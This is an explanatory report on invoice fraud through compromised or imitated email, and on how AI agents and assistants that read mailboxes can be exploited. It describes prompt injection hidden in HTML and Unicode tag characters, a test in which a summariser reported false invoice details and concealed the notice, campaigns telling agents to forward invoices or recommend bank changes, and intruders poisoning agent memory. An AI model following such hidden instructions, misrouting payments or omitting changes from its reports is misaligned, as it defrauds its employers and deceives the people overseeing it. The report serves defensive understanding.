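# AI agents, compromised inboxes and subtle edits to authentic content

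## How payment fraud works by changing one detail

Business email compromise is fraud in which a criminal uses a hijacked or imitated business email account to redirect money or obtain information. It targets people and organisations that routinely send money, such as manufacturers paying suppliers, towns paying contractors and couples buying a house. The FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam*, a public notice with figures up to the end of 2016, sorted the fraud into five variants. Some use an invented request, such as an urgent transfer order in a chief executive's name. Another exploits a real commercial relationship by asking a company to pay a longstanding supplier's invoice into a different account. One name for this variant at the time was the "Invoice Modification Scheme".

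The goods, the debt and the amount are all real, and the criminal changes one line. This is a subtle edit, meaning a change to one or a few details of otherwise authentic content, chosen so that the content still looks right but leads to harm.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion. Losses were $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024. Only investment fraud cost victims more in 2025. Losses that year averaged about $123,000 per complaint, roughly six times the average for all the crimes in the report. MPR News' *City of Underwood lost nearly $437,000 in email scam, according to charges* (2026) describes a small Minnesota city that lost more than its entire budget to an email impersonating an employee of an engineering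 company.

The $3.05 billion covers every variant of the fraud, so the share from altered invoices is unknown. It also excludes unreported losses. Only 135 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of about $30 million, but victims usually can't tell how the sender wrote the message. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) adds filings from banks and police forces around the world, and reports 305,033 incidents and $55.5 billion in "exposed" losses between October 2013 and December 2023.

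### One invoice, step by step

In this invented example, a supplier of machine parts has delivered an order to a manufacturer and is about to send an invoice for 48,200 euros, payable in thirty days. The supplier's bank account number ends in 4471. The manufacturer receives all its invoices in one shared accounts mailbox.

The intruder first gets into a mailbox, in this version the supplier's. Kroll, a firm that investigates hundreds of these incidents a year, reports in *The Industrialized Fraud Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) that they usually start with phishing or stolen login details. A second login factor, such as a code on a phone, helps less than many companies assume, because attackers often let the user complete the login and then steal or abuse the logged-in session.

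The intruder then quietly reads old mail to learn who approves payments, how the two companies write to each other and when money normally moves. AI tools now speed up this work. The intruder also sets mailbox rules, the same feature that people use to file newsletters. In *What a $545,000 email scam in a South Carolina beach town reveals* (Sellers, 2026), a Kroll executive explains that one kind of rule alerts the intruder as soon as a payment-related message arrives, and that the intruder diverts the real recipient's replies out of sight. These rules are among the few traces that the fraud leaves in a mailbox. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells firms in its alert *More businesses hit by email account compromises* (2026) to look for forwarding and filtering rules that they did not set up.

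When the real invoice goes out, the intruder sends a second copy from the same email account, with the same layout, invoice number, amount and due date. The bank account number now ends in 9036, and the intruder has added a sentence to the message saying that the supplier has changed banks. The new number belongs to a real account, so it passes a check for valid format. If the manufacturer writes back to ask about the change, an inbox rule hides the question from the supplier's staff and the intruder answers it.

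The manufacturer pays on time. For the next few weeks neither side suspects a problem, because the manufacturer believes it has settled the bill and the supplier believes its customer is a little late. They discover the fraud when the supplier chases the payment, by which time the money has usually left the account ending in 9036.

A clerk can check the second invoice carefully and still miss the fraud. The company did order these parts, they arrived, the price is right, and the bill comes from the person who normally sends it. Paubox's *Town lost $545,000 after verifying payment change by email* (2026), a post by an email security company, notes that an attacker inside an existing conversation removes the signals that staff rely on, because the project, the invoice number and the payment history are all genuine. Only the account number is false, and staff are unlikely to know the correct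 one by heart.

In thread hijacking, the attacker sends the altered invoice as a reply in an existing email conversation, which makes it more credible. The earlier messages appear below the new one, and the reader takes them as evidence of who is writing. An attacker without access to the thread can paste old messages below a new one, which looks much the same on screen.

### Why the message passes email authentication

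Email's basic protocol lets a sender write any address in the "From" line, so mail providers run extra checks. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) has the sending server add a cryptographic signature tied to a domain. DMARC connects these two checks to the address the reader sees. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current standard, specifies that a message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line.

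A message from a hijacked account passes all three checks, even when they work correctly, because the supplier's own mail service sends it and signs it with the supplier's own key. None of the three protocols checks whether the person using the account works for the supplier. DKIM protects a signed message against alteration in transit, but the intruder sends the altered invoice as a new message, which gets its own valid signature.

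Herr and Levine write that a DMARC pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain, but "does not guarantee" that the message is safe. Analysis of content, including account numbers, is outside DMARC's scope, as are visually similar domain names. An attacker who registers a lookalike domain can publish SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it and pass. Where domain owners and mail providers enforce DMARC, it does prevent a stranger's server from sending mail under the supplier's exact domain. An attacker who wants to be convincing must then either steal an account or register a near-copy of the name.

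### Whose inbox the intruder controls

A compromised inbox is a mailbox that an intruder can read and send from. The intruder's options depend heavily on which company's mailbox it is, and many attackers have no access to a compromised inbox.

| Compromised inbox | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can write | What the attacker can suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's | The supplier's invoices and whatever its customers send it | Mail from the supplier's real address, inside real threads | The payer's questions to the supplier |
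| The payer's | Incoming invoices, internal approvals, payment routines | Mail from a colleague's real address | The genuine invoice, and reminders or warnings from the supplier |
| None | Public records, and anything that the parties send to the attacker by mistake | New mail from the attacker's own addresses | Nothing in either mailbox |

An attacker who controls the supplier's inbox can write as the supplier from its real address. IRONSCALES's *Compromised Vendor M365 Account Issues Fraudulent Banking-Change Instructions Across Four Mailboxes* describes one such attempt in May 2025. An intruder using the Microsoft 365 account of an industrial supplier in California wrote to four mailboxes at a maker of specialty ingredients over three days. The messages had subject lines such as "Payment Update" and asked for confirmation of updated banking details. They contained no links or attachments,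 came from a domain dating from 1999, and passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks. IRONSCALES sells email security, names neither company and credits its own product with the catch, so the account is partly an advertisement, but its explanation is still useful. It says the messages stood out because a known contact had suddenly raised bank details with several people at once, which was out of character. An intruder who had replied only once, in one invoice thread, would have given the software much less evidence.

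An attacker who controls the payer's inbox can see the genuine invoice arrive and hide or delete it, but cannot write from the supplier's address. *Academic Institution Loses $60k to Email Attack* (Fein, 2020) describes an attacker who got around this limit. An academic institution in the Asia-Pacific region paid over $60,000 on a false invoice in the name of Siemens, an established supplier, after an intruder took over one of the institution's own accounts. The attacker tried again a week later. By then the institution had installed software from Darktrace, Fein's employer, which recorded the second attempt.

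The attack began with a login from an unusual address in the United Arab Emirates. Less than fifty minutes later, the intruder had created a rule to delete the supplier's incoming mail and redirect it to the intruder. The intruder found an authentic thread about an invoice from siemens.com, copied the invoice's exact format, set up the domain siemesm.com and changed the bank details. After sending a test message, the intruder staged a correspondence between the false Siemens address and the hijacked account, then brought in the accounts team with a request for $78,000. The request would have looked like a bill from a familiar supplier that a colleague had already accepted. Darktrace's software held the messages back. This is again a vendor's report about its own product, though the method matches what Kroll and the FBI describe.

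An intruder in the payer's mailbox could also delete the genuine invoice and put an altered copy in its place, which the Siemens attacker did not need to do. IMAP, a standard protocol for reading mail, allows this by letting programs save messages directly into a folder. The copy can carry the supplier's exact address, and it is never sent as an email, so the SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks don't run.

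An attacker without access to anyone's inbox or network can still write a well-informed message from a lookalike address, at least when the payer is a public body. Paubox points out that contract awards, council minutes and permit filings name the contractors, describe the projects and often give the payment schedule.

### The Surfside Beach case

In March 2026 the town of Surfside Beach, South Carolina, owed Wildcat Contractors a fourth payment for burying power and fibre-optic lines. On the morning of 9 March, the town's public works director and the contractor's chief executive exchanged messages about the timing of the cheque, according to an interview with the Wall Street Journal reporter who covered the case in WFAE's *SC beach town loses $500,000 in phishing scam* (2026). Ninety minutes later, somebody posing as the contractor's project manager asked for an electronic transfer instead.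 On 13 March the town sent $545,598.30 to an account in Utah.

The impostor's domain replaced the "l" in "wildcat" with a capital "i", which looks identical in common email fonts. A second false domain, surfsidesbeach.org, imitated the town. The scammers used the two domains to intercept the conversation, and at various points each side wrote to them believing it was writing to the other. An attacker without access to a victim's mailbox can therefore gain some of the powers that access would give, because people who reply to a lookalike address send the attacker their messages. The payment form carried a Los Angeles callback number and a signature that, as Sellers reports, the contractor's chief executive thought somebody had copied from an unrelated document, but neither side noticed the fraud for 45 days.

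Whether an intruder also had access to a real mailbox remains in dispute. The town's forensic investigators found no improper access to its email accounts. According to WWAY's *Surfside Beach says investigators traced $545K payment scam to contractor’s side*, the mayor said insurance investigators had placed the breach on the contractor's side. The contractor denied that anyone had compromised its email. Both have a financial interest in the answer. The ninety-minute gap suggests mailbox access, since a stranger could not have learned from public records that two people had just discussed a cheque, but the timing could be luck.

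Before paying, the town emailed the contractor's genuine domain to ask for a confirming phone call and received a reply with a phone number. Paubox, drawing on a report the town released, says nobody has established whether an employee or the scammers wrote that reply. If the scammers sent it from the genuine domain, they had access to the contractor's inbox after all.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker can and cannot do. For subtle edits to payment messages, the attacker controls one or a few values in a message and has some way to get it to the payer. Everything else is authentic or faithfully copied, including the supplier, the order, the invoice number, the amount, the due date, the layout and often the earlier conversation. The attacker does not control the payer's bank, the supplier's telephone or the payer's own stored records.

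In the running example, the harmful detail is the account number that includes the digits 9036. Changing other details can also divert a payment or help to divert it. At Surfside Beach, the payment method changed from cheque to transfer along with the account. The FBI had already noted that switch in property sales in 2016. If a form has a false phone number, a payer who calls to check the details reaches the attacker. A false reply address sends the rest of the conversation to the attacker.

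The same FBI notice describes criminals who went beyond a single invoice and changed the remittance details to redirect all of a supplier's incoming payments. In a modern accounts department, the natural target is the vendor master record, where the payer stores a supplier's bank details. The attacker cannot edit that record directly, so they need an employee to believe the message and make the change. After that, even payments for genuine invoices go to the wrong account.

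The attacker succeeds when the payer pays a real debt into an account the attacker controls and nobody stops or reverses the payment in time. A payer who has been deceived can therefore still get the money back. WFAE reports that the FBI gives a 75% success rate for recovering funds when the victim discovers the fraud within three days. In 2025, the FBI froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion in attempted thefts that its recovery team handled, across all types of fraud.

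Recovering the money also depends partly on luck. In April 2025 a city government office in Oregon wired over $6 million to a fraudulent account. A home buyer in Missouri had reported the same account a month earlier after sending it $1.3 million, so the bank holding the account had already frozen it, and the city's bank could recall the wire. Such a recovery shows little about how well the payer checked its mail. The measure of whether a clerk or a piece of software resisted the attack is whether the wrong account number went into the payment.

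### When an agent reads the mailbox

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read mail, send messages, edit files or prepare payments. Suppose the manufacturer in the running example puts an agent in charge of its accounts mailbox. The agent reads each new message, matches invoices to purchase orders, pays those that match and reports its payments to the finance manager every evening. The invoice for 48,200 euros arrives, and the account number on it ends in 9036.

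Some tricks that work on people are less effective against software. A capital "I" and a lowercase "l" can look alike on a screen, but they are different characters to a computer, so a program will catch "wiidcat" immediately if it compares the sender's domain with the one on file. This check doesn't help when a supplier's inbox has been compromised, because the email comes from the correct domain.

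Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness that clerks do not have in the same form. An attacker places text in content that a model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. An invoice might contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, to use a different account and leave the change out of the agent's evening report. A clerk would not see it, and would find it absurd if they did. A model receives the invoice and its employer's instructions as text in the same input, and may act on both.

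The altered invoice in the running example falsely states that the supplier's account ends in 9036, but it contains no line instructing the agent. The agent does what the manufacturer asked, using the wrong account number. A November 2026 post on Darktrace's blog describes the same two dangers for AI shopping assistants. Attackers can hide instructions in web pages, and they can also publish fake reviews that mislead an assistant without instructing it to do anything.

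Prompt injection doesn't require a compromised inbox, because anyone who knows the address of the accounts mailbox can send it a message with a hidden instruction. A real thread and a real sender help much more when the attacker is trying to pass off a false account number, and an attacker who can supply them can usually already read someone's email.

Figures on how many companies let an agent read their mail and act on it are hard to find, and figures for agents that can also make payments are even scarcer. Security vendors' recent comments suggest that agents with wide access are no longer unusual. According to another November 2026 post on Darktrace's blog, Microsoft has begun to treat AI agents as a new category of insider risk, alongside employees, because the agents work around the clock with broad access to data, applications and other agents.

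## What an AI assistant gives an intruder in a mailbox

Many email programs now include an AI assistant, such as Microsoft's Copilot, that can search the mailbox, summarise what it finds and draft replies. An intruder who takes over an account can use the assistant as freely as the owner can.

That matters because planning an invoice fraud means reading through a lot of old mail, most of it about something else.

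### Barracuda's demonstration

In August 2026 the email security company Barracuda published a test of how much of this work an assistant can take over. *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* describes a simulated attack in which the company's red team, staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses, used Copilot.

The test began with the attackers already inside one employee's account at the company that would make the payment. A single alert about an unusual login could expose them, so they had Copilot create an inbox rule that moved sign-in notifications to the Deleted Items folder. They then used it to work out who was who in the company and what the employee was currently discussing, and found an ongoing thread with the chief executive. Copilot drafted a message to the chief executive in the employee's style, with a gap for a link.

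The chief executive clicked the link, which looked like an invoice. The link led through a server between the browser and the real login page. That server copied the session token, the data that keeps a user logged in. The attackers could then use the token to enter the account without facing the second login factor.

They set up the same rule there, then asked for a summary of recent financial mail. Within seconds Copilot returned a briefing on invoices and upcoming transfers, with amounts. One item, a $247,500 wire for a county contract, was awaiting final approval.

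From here the attack is a subtle edit, because the payment already existed in the scenario and the attackers only had to change where it went. Copilot drafted a message to the finance team in the chief executive's usual tone, naming the transfer and asking the team to change the bank details before approving it. The finance team made the change and sent the money. The attacker in the Siemens case also had a mailbox on the payer's side, but had to register a lookalike domain to pose as the supplier. Barracuda's attackers posed as the payer's own chief executive instead.

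The finance team wrote back to confirm. A forwarding rule sent the team's messages to an outside address and hid them from the chief executive, so the attackers could answer any questions until the payment went out. The attackers finally used Copilot to find the messages connected with the fraud, and deleted them.

Copilot probably saved the intruder the most time on reading. Drafting in two people's styles would also have taken a stranger some effort. Its help with inbox rules matters less, since making one by hand takes minutes. The Siemens attacker had one running within fifty minutes of logging in, before assistants like Copilot existed. Copilot's only part in the original break-in and the copying of the session token was writing the message that carried the link. The intruder still needed a bank account to receive the money, and the finance team still had to decide to change the payment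 details.

Barracuda gives no timings except "within seconds" for the financial briefing, and it didn't run the same attack by hand for comparison. It also doesn't say who played the finance team, so the test doesn't show how often real staff would comply. The test does show that the stages of the attack work together. Barracuda sells products that it says would have caught the attack.

### Criminals who bring their own AI

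Criminals were already using AI to search stolen mailboxes without needing the victim's assistant. EvilTokens, a service launched in February 2026, sold access over the messaging app Telegram for $1,500 plus $500 a month. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) describes a chatbot with ready-made searches for wire transfers, supplier invoices, the staff who move money and the best people to impersonate. It could also summarise and translate mail, and recommend a fraud. Microsoft says criminals used to spend days or weeks searching a mailbox for ways to commit fraud, and that EvilTokens largely automated this work, doing it in minutes.

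According to the security group Cisco Talos's summary of research by the security company Sekoia, Llama models scored each mailbox for financial exposure, GPT-4o-mini translated the emails, and the system produced three fraud scenarios tailored to each mailbox. None of these models was close to the state of the art by 2026, so this kind of sorting doesn't seem to need a very capable model.

EvilTokens also helped criminals break in, which an assistant inside the victim's account cannot do. Its best-known method abused a login process meant for devices such as printers and smart TVs, where the user approves the device by typing a short code into a browser. The criminal sent the victim a deceptive email that led to a web page. When the victim opened the page, it started a login on the criminal's behalf and displayed a fresh code. Once the victim entered that code on Microsoft's real site, the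 criminal gained access without the victim giving away a password.

Talos recovered two emails of this kind from April 2026, sent through a closely related criminal panel. In both, the sender posed as an accounts contact at a real Wisconsin contractor and asked a life-sciences company about unpaid invoices. Both emails failed SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks. Once such a lure succeeds, the criminal can send the next message from a genuine account, and it will pass all three.

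Microsoft linked EvilTokens to about 1,000 criminal users and more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*). In September 2026, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 EvilTokens websites under a court order and disabled at least 150 other domains. London police arrested two men and released them on bail.

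How much money the criminals stole is much less clear. Microsoft linked 13 complaints made to the FBI, with losses of about $1.7 million, to EvilTokens activity, and considers that total conservative. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase traced about $1.1 million in payments to the service, and criminals are unlikely to have spent that much to steal only $1.7 million. The average loss per complaint was about $131,000, close to the $123,000 average for all business email compromise in 2025. Thirteen cases are too few to be conclusive, but they give no sign that AI made individual thefts larger.

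*AI-powered Phishing-as-a-Service* (Pieterse, 2026) examines two other criminal kits similar to EvilTokens, which the security company Eye Security found during an investigation. One uses a language model to turn stolen mail into a structured summary of the victim's finances, including invoices, purchase orders, the steps for approving a payment and the total that customers owe. The model can run on the criminals' own hardware, so no AI company can cut off their access.

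The other kit has no AI features. It checks each stolen mailbox every five minutes for words such as "invoice" and "wire" and forwards the matches to the criminal. A keyword filter is mostly sufficient for an intruder who only wants to know when a bill arrives. A language model helps with questions that have no obvious keyword, such as whose approval the finance team accepts without argument.

### A million invoices and no mailbox

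AI can also help a fraudster who has no access to anyone's mail. In September 2026 Microsoft described a campaign of more than a million emails, sent between 3 and 5 August, mostly to users in the United States. In each email, the sender posed as an executive of the recipient's company and told the accounts department to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000. The request was followed by an invoice in the name of ServiceNow, a business software company, and then by a forged conversation in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase.

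Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had compromised the organisations named in the emails. The attacker had registered a ServiceNow lookalike domain on 31 July, days before the campaign. The evidence of AI use is in the templates, which had long explanatory comments in their code and a very uniform structure. Microsoft says these signs don't establish how much of the content AI produced.

This is thread hijacking with a forged thread. The "forwarded" messages lacked the usual header details, some subject lines contained misspellings, and the invoice numbers were largely the same across targets. A mail provider that sees thousands of copies can use that repetition to block them.

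The campaign's bigger weakness is that the debt was invented. A clerk who looks for a matching purchase order will usually find none, unless the company is a ServiceNow customer with a renewal due. The county contract in Barracuda's test would pass the same check. AI makes it very easy to produce a plausible invoice, but the attacker still needs inside information, usually from a mailbox, to learn of a real upcoming payment. Microsoft gives no figure for losses, so it is unclear how much the campaign earned, if anything.

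### Speed, scale and privileges

Barracuda concludes that assistants don't create new privileges, but help attackers use stolen access faster, more effectively and on a larger scale. The point about privileges looks right for Copilot in this test. It could read what the chief executive could read, and a patient intruder could have found the same transfer by hand.

Pieterse reached a similar view from two real criminal kits. Neither contained new techniques, but one operator could now use them against dozens of victims from a single dashboard, with less skill than before. This is better evidence than Barracuda's own test because criminals built the software to use it.

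The case that an AI assistant lets an intruder search more mailboxes is stronger than the case that it lets them commit fraud faster. An earlier Microsoft analysis, from April 2026, followed intruders who broke into many accounts and then concentrated on people in financial or executive roles, searching their mail for wire details and pending invoices. Some registered a new device within ten minutes to keep their access, while others waited several hours before creating inbox rules or taking mail, to avoid notice. However fast the search is, a fraudster also has to wait for a real payment to fall due. But if AI reads the mail, one person can monitor dozens of mailboxes during that wait.

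Assistants may also make an intruder harder to detect. Barracuda points out that one question to Copilot avoids the suspicious search patterns and bulk downloads that security software looks for. Criminals who use their own model have to get the mail out of the account first, and Microsoft gives its customers search queries for spotting that kind of unusual access. But an assistant can also leave traces if the company logs what people ask it. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026), an account of Barracuda's research, advises companies to monitor for unusual AI-assisted activity. Requests to hide all login alerts would be a good first thing to look for.

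The claim about privileges is weaker for an agent that has access to other systems. Suppose an intruder has a login for the manufacturer's accounts mailbox but not for its payment software. If an agent reads that mailbox and can also prepare payments, the intruder may be able to reach the payment software by writing to the agent, even though nobody has granted any new permissions.

### The owner's own agent

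In Barracuda's test, Copilot acted when the attackers asked it to. The manufacturer's agent in the running example works unattended and pays invoices. Barracuda didn't test an agent like that, so the risks described here are inferences from how mailboxes and agents work.

An intruder who controls the payer's inbox, the accounts mailbox where the agent works, can create mail rules that delete the supplier's genuine invoice, or a warning from the supplier about fraud, before the agent reads it. The agent can then compare the remaining messages carefully and find them consistent, because the intruder has removed any that contradict them. An agent with permission to list the rules could look for ones that hide mail, but it would also need a way to tell the owner's rules from the intruder's.

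Some agents also keep a stored memory of notes that carry over from one task to the next. An intruder who can write to the agent as a trusted colleague might get it to record that the supplier's account now ends in 9036. If the company later discovered the break-in, changed the password and deleted the intruder's rules, the note would still be there, and the agent could apply it to next month's genuine invoice. Pieterse describes criminal kits that already try to outlast a password change by registering a new sign-in key on the victim's account. A false note would go on diverting money even after the intruder had lost all access. Cleaning up after a break-in therefore has to include the agent's memory.

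Pieterse shows that a single stolen Microsoft login can already open several of the company's services, including Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive. An agent may also be connected to accounting software, a bank or a supplier portal, which the intruder could then reach without stealing those logins.

How much of this the intruder can use depends on how the agent recognises its owner. If the stolen session also opens the agent's chat window, the intruder can give the agent orders. If the agent takes instructions by email, a message from the finance manager's real account may be enough. The order seems to come from someone entitled to give it, so the intruder doesn't need to hide text in an invoice.

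### When the intruder answers the question

A careful agent might notice that 9036 doesn't match the number on file and ask before paying. If it asks by email, it can rely on the answer only if neither mailbox is compromised.

An intruder in the supplier's inbox can hide and answer the agent's question just as they would a clerk's.

If the intruder controls the finance manager's inbox on the payer's side, an agent that asks the manager for approval gets it from the intruder, and the manager sees neither the request nor the reply. If the intruder controls only the accounts mailbox, the agent's question reaches the supplier, who writes back that nothing has changed. The intruder can then hide that reply and save a forged one in the folder, or simply hide it if the agent takes silence as consent.

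If an agent tries to verify an email by replying to a lookalike address, its question goes to the attacker. The agent can avoid this by writing to the address on file, but this doesn't work if an attacker has hijacked the real account.

Some arithmetic shows how little such a confirmation is worth. Suppose that 5% of requests to change bank details are fraudulent, and that a real supplier always confirms a genuine change and always denies a false one. Let *c* be the chance that whoever sent a fraudulent request also controls the answer. After a "yes", the probability that the request is fraudulent is

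0.05*c* / (0.05*c* + 0.95).

If *c* is 1, the probability stays at 5% after the agent asks. If *c* is 0.8, it falls only to about 4%. For a channel the attacker is very unlikely to control, such as a phone number already on file, *c* might be 0.01, and the probability drops to about 0.05%. These inputs are invented, but the result depends mostly on *c*. A more capable model cannot lower *c* by reading the reply more closely, because the intruder can send the same words from the same address as the supplier would. Asking again by email doesn't help, because the same person answers.

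People also make the mistake of seeking confirmation by email, as Barracuda's finance team and the town of Surfside Beach did. But an uneasy clerk can ask the manager in person, while an agent may only be able to ask by email. The agent can also send the question, receive the answer and pay overnight, before anyone at either company is awake to notice. The evening report would then list the new account as confirmed by the supplier, which might well stop the finance manager from checking it.

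## Hidden instructions that make an agent misreport or misroute an invoice

An agent can pay the wrong account even when the visible invoice is correct. Suppose an invoice shows the supplier's real account, ending in 4471, but the email contains a hidden instruction to pay the account ending in 9036 without reporting the change. If the agent follows the instruction, it changes the account number itself. A clerk who later compares the emailed invoice with the vendor master record will find that the account numbers match.

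If the agent reads the whole day's mail together, a hidden instruction about how to handle a supplier's invoice could arrive in a separate message from a stranger.

Some hidden instructions change the agent's data flow, meaning the values it puts into its actions, such as an account number or an address. The agent might then summarize an invoice with the wrong amount. Other instructions change its control flow, meaning which actions it takes and in what order, for instance by making it forward an invoice it should have left alone.

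### How a person and a model read different text

An email is sent as source text. It has headers, which give the sender, recipient and route, and usually a body in HTML, the markup language of web pages. The HTML contains the words of the message and directions for displaying them. A mail program follows those directions to display the message, and most people see only this displayed version.

An AI tool starts from the same source text but usually doesn't render it. It extracts the body, often joins it to the headers, adds its developer's instructions and sends everything to the model as one input. The model's reply becomes a summary, a draft or an action. A sender can therefore include words that reach the model but that a person reading the email won't see, for example by making them white on a white background, shrinking them to nothing or putting them in an HTML comment, which mail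 programs never display. Many emails also contain a plain-text version of the body for programs that can't show HTML, and the two versions don't have to match.

Some tools make this worse by deleting the markup, including the styling that hid a sentence, but keeping all the words. The model then receives the hidden sentence as an ordinary line of the message.

Attackers can also hide text without styling by using "tag characters", which mirror the ordinary letters and digits in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) explain in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that these characters were meant to mark a text's language and are now largely out of use. Most fonts don't display them, but software still receives them, and some models can read them as normal text.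 According to Robust Intelligence (2024), the security researcher Riley Goodside showed in January 2024 that tag characters could hide a prompt injection.

Invisible text matters only if the tool passes it to the model. Arntz (2026) notes in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that this depends on how each tool extracts and prepares an email. Even if the text gets through, the model may ignore it, but no known method makes a model reliably follow instructions in one part of its input and treat the rest only as material to read. Sublime Security, which sells protection against prompt injection, says in *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* that nobody can fully prevent it at present.

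### Forcepoint's laboratory test

In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint published a test of how one hidden instruction affected summaries of one invoice email. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a small summariser built for the test. An add-in for Microsoft Outlook took a message's headers and body, and a script joined them into a single prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then wrote a summary, which the add-in displayed. The model's only standing instruction was to summarise the email.

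Gibney prepared two versions of the email, which looked the same in Outlook except for extra white space above the sign-off. One version contained 472 characters of hidden text, nearly half of the 1,009 characters that reached the model. This text gave different details, presented them as authoritative, and instructed the summariser not to mention the notice or the visible version. Gibney set the criteria for success before running each version ten times.

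| Detail in the summary | Clean email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| False amount, 46,200 euros | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time, 3 September 2026 at 14:00 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Genuine name, Diego Siciliani | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genuine deadline, 21 August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. None of the altered summaries mixed genuine and false details, which might have made a reader suspicious, and none mentioned the hidden notice.

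An agent that matches invoices to purchase orders should reject an amount five times too high, so a thief probably wouldn't choose one. A false bank account number would get past that check, but Gibney didn't try to change one. The model might be less likely to follow an instruction to change bank details than one to change a date, but nothing in this test suggests so.

Ten successes in ten runs is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the runs were independent, an attack that works 74% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten. These runs were far from independent because Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its word choice, to zero, so they were close to ten copies of one run. They show that the result is repeatable for this email, wording and model.

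The test also combined invisible text with an instruction, so, as Gibney points out, it doesn't show the effect of either alone. A hidden second set of invoice details might have misled the model without any instruction, and the instruction might have worked even if it had been visible.

### What the missing safeguards mean for commercial products

Gibney deliberately left out every recommended safeguard and describes the result as the most vulnerable way to build such a system. A better summariser would pass on only the text the user can see, or at least check for hidden styling. It would also keep the headers separate from the body, label the email as untrusted and compare the summary with the original. Any of these measures might have stopped the test email, so the 100% success rate can't be used to estimate how often the attack would work on Copilot or any other commercial assistant.

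Forcepoint ran the test in a throwaway account on a summariser with no defences, so the measurement doesn't prove that the attack works reliably in production conditions. Gibney has said that it does, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company.

But commercial products have had the same weakness. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs a project on AI security at the nonprofit OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot through emails and documents in 2024, sometimes with hidden text. Microsoft introduced Prompt Shields, a filter for such attacks, the same year. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* describes a 2025 case in which zero-size text made a "summarize this email" feature send the user a false security alert.

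Companies have also responded differently to invisible Unicode characters. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes a coding agent that read them as instructions until its maker, Sourcegraph, fixed the problem. When the security company FireTail reported a similar weakness in Google's Gemini in September 2025, Google classed it as social engineering and declined to fix it, according to BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII smuggling prompt injection vulnerability*. These cases are all at least a year old and the products have changed since, but they show that a buyer shouldn't assume a well-known assistant removes hidden text.

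### Invoice fraud with instructions for an agent

On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security observed criminals using hidden instructions in an invoice fraud. It published its report, *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*, on 26 October. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the findings in detail.

The visible part of the emails closely resembled the ServiceNow campaign from August. The emails included an invoice for about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's company, added a forged conversation and mentioned a 10% discount that was about to expire. Most recipients were financial controllers.

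The attacker also hid an instruction for an agent in the email, writing it in invisible Unicode tag characters inside a block of invisible HTML. The instruction was only to forward the email, with the PDF invoice unchanged, to an address that looked like an accounts-payable mailbox at the target's own company.

The forward would change the invoice's apparent sender but none of its details. The accounts staff would receive the bill from the controller's real account instead of from a stranger, and might reasonably assume that the controller had looked at it. This would work only if a mailbox with that name existed and an agent with permission to forward mail was reading the controller's inbox. The attacker could risk guessing, since the visible invoice might still fool the controller if no agent was there.

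Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the message. It's unclear whether the models that never mentioned the text ignored the instruction or never received it in readable form. Trent doesn't name the models or say how many responded in each way, and doesn't report that any model tried to forward the invoice or that any company paid.

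On 7 October, Barracuda had described an example closer to the manufacturer's case. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that a hidden block in an invoice email instructed a summarising AI to list changing a vendor's payment details as a priority action in its summary. The employee would then see the request as a recommendation from their own assistant. A developer quoted by Arntz argues that people have learned to distrust email but not the assistant that summarises it.

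Barracuda presented this as a real-world example, but the published accounts leave out who received it and whether it worked. Its report also covered a campaign that paired a password-protected attachment, meant for the person, with hidden text that could make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread that campaign was. In another of its examples, the subtle edit would be to a program instead of an invoice: planted web documentation could lead a coding assistant to add a line to login software that leaks users' credentials.

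### How common hidden instructions are

Invisible characters in email are a poor measure of prompt injection, as Microsoft's researchers discovered when they searched for Unicode tag characters to find it. Their first search kept picking up harmless emails with the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which contain tag characters. After they excluded those emojis, the search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Weekday volumes reached 2.37 million later that month and stayed high until mid-May.

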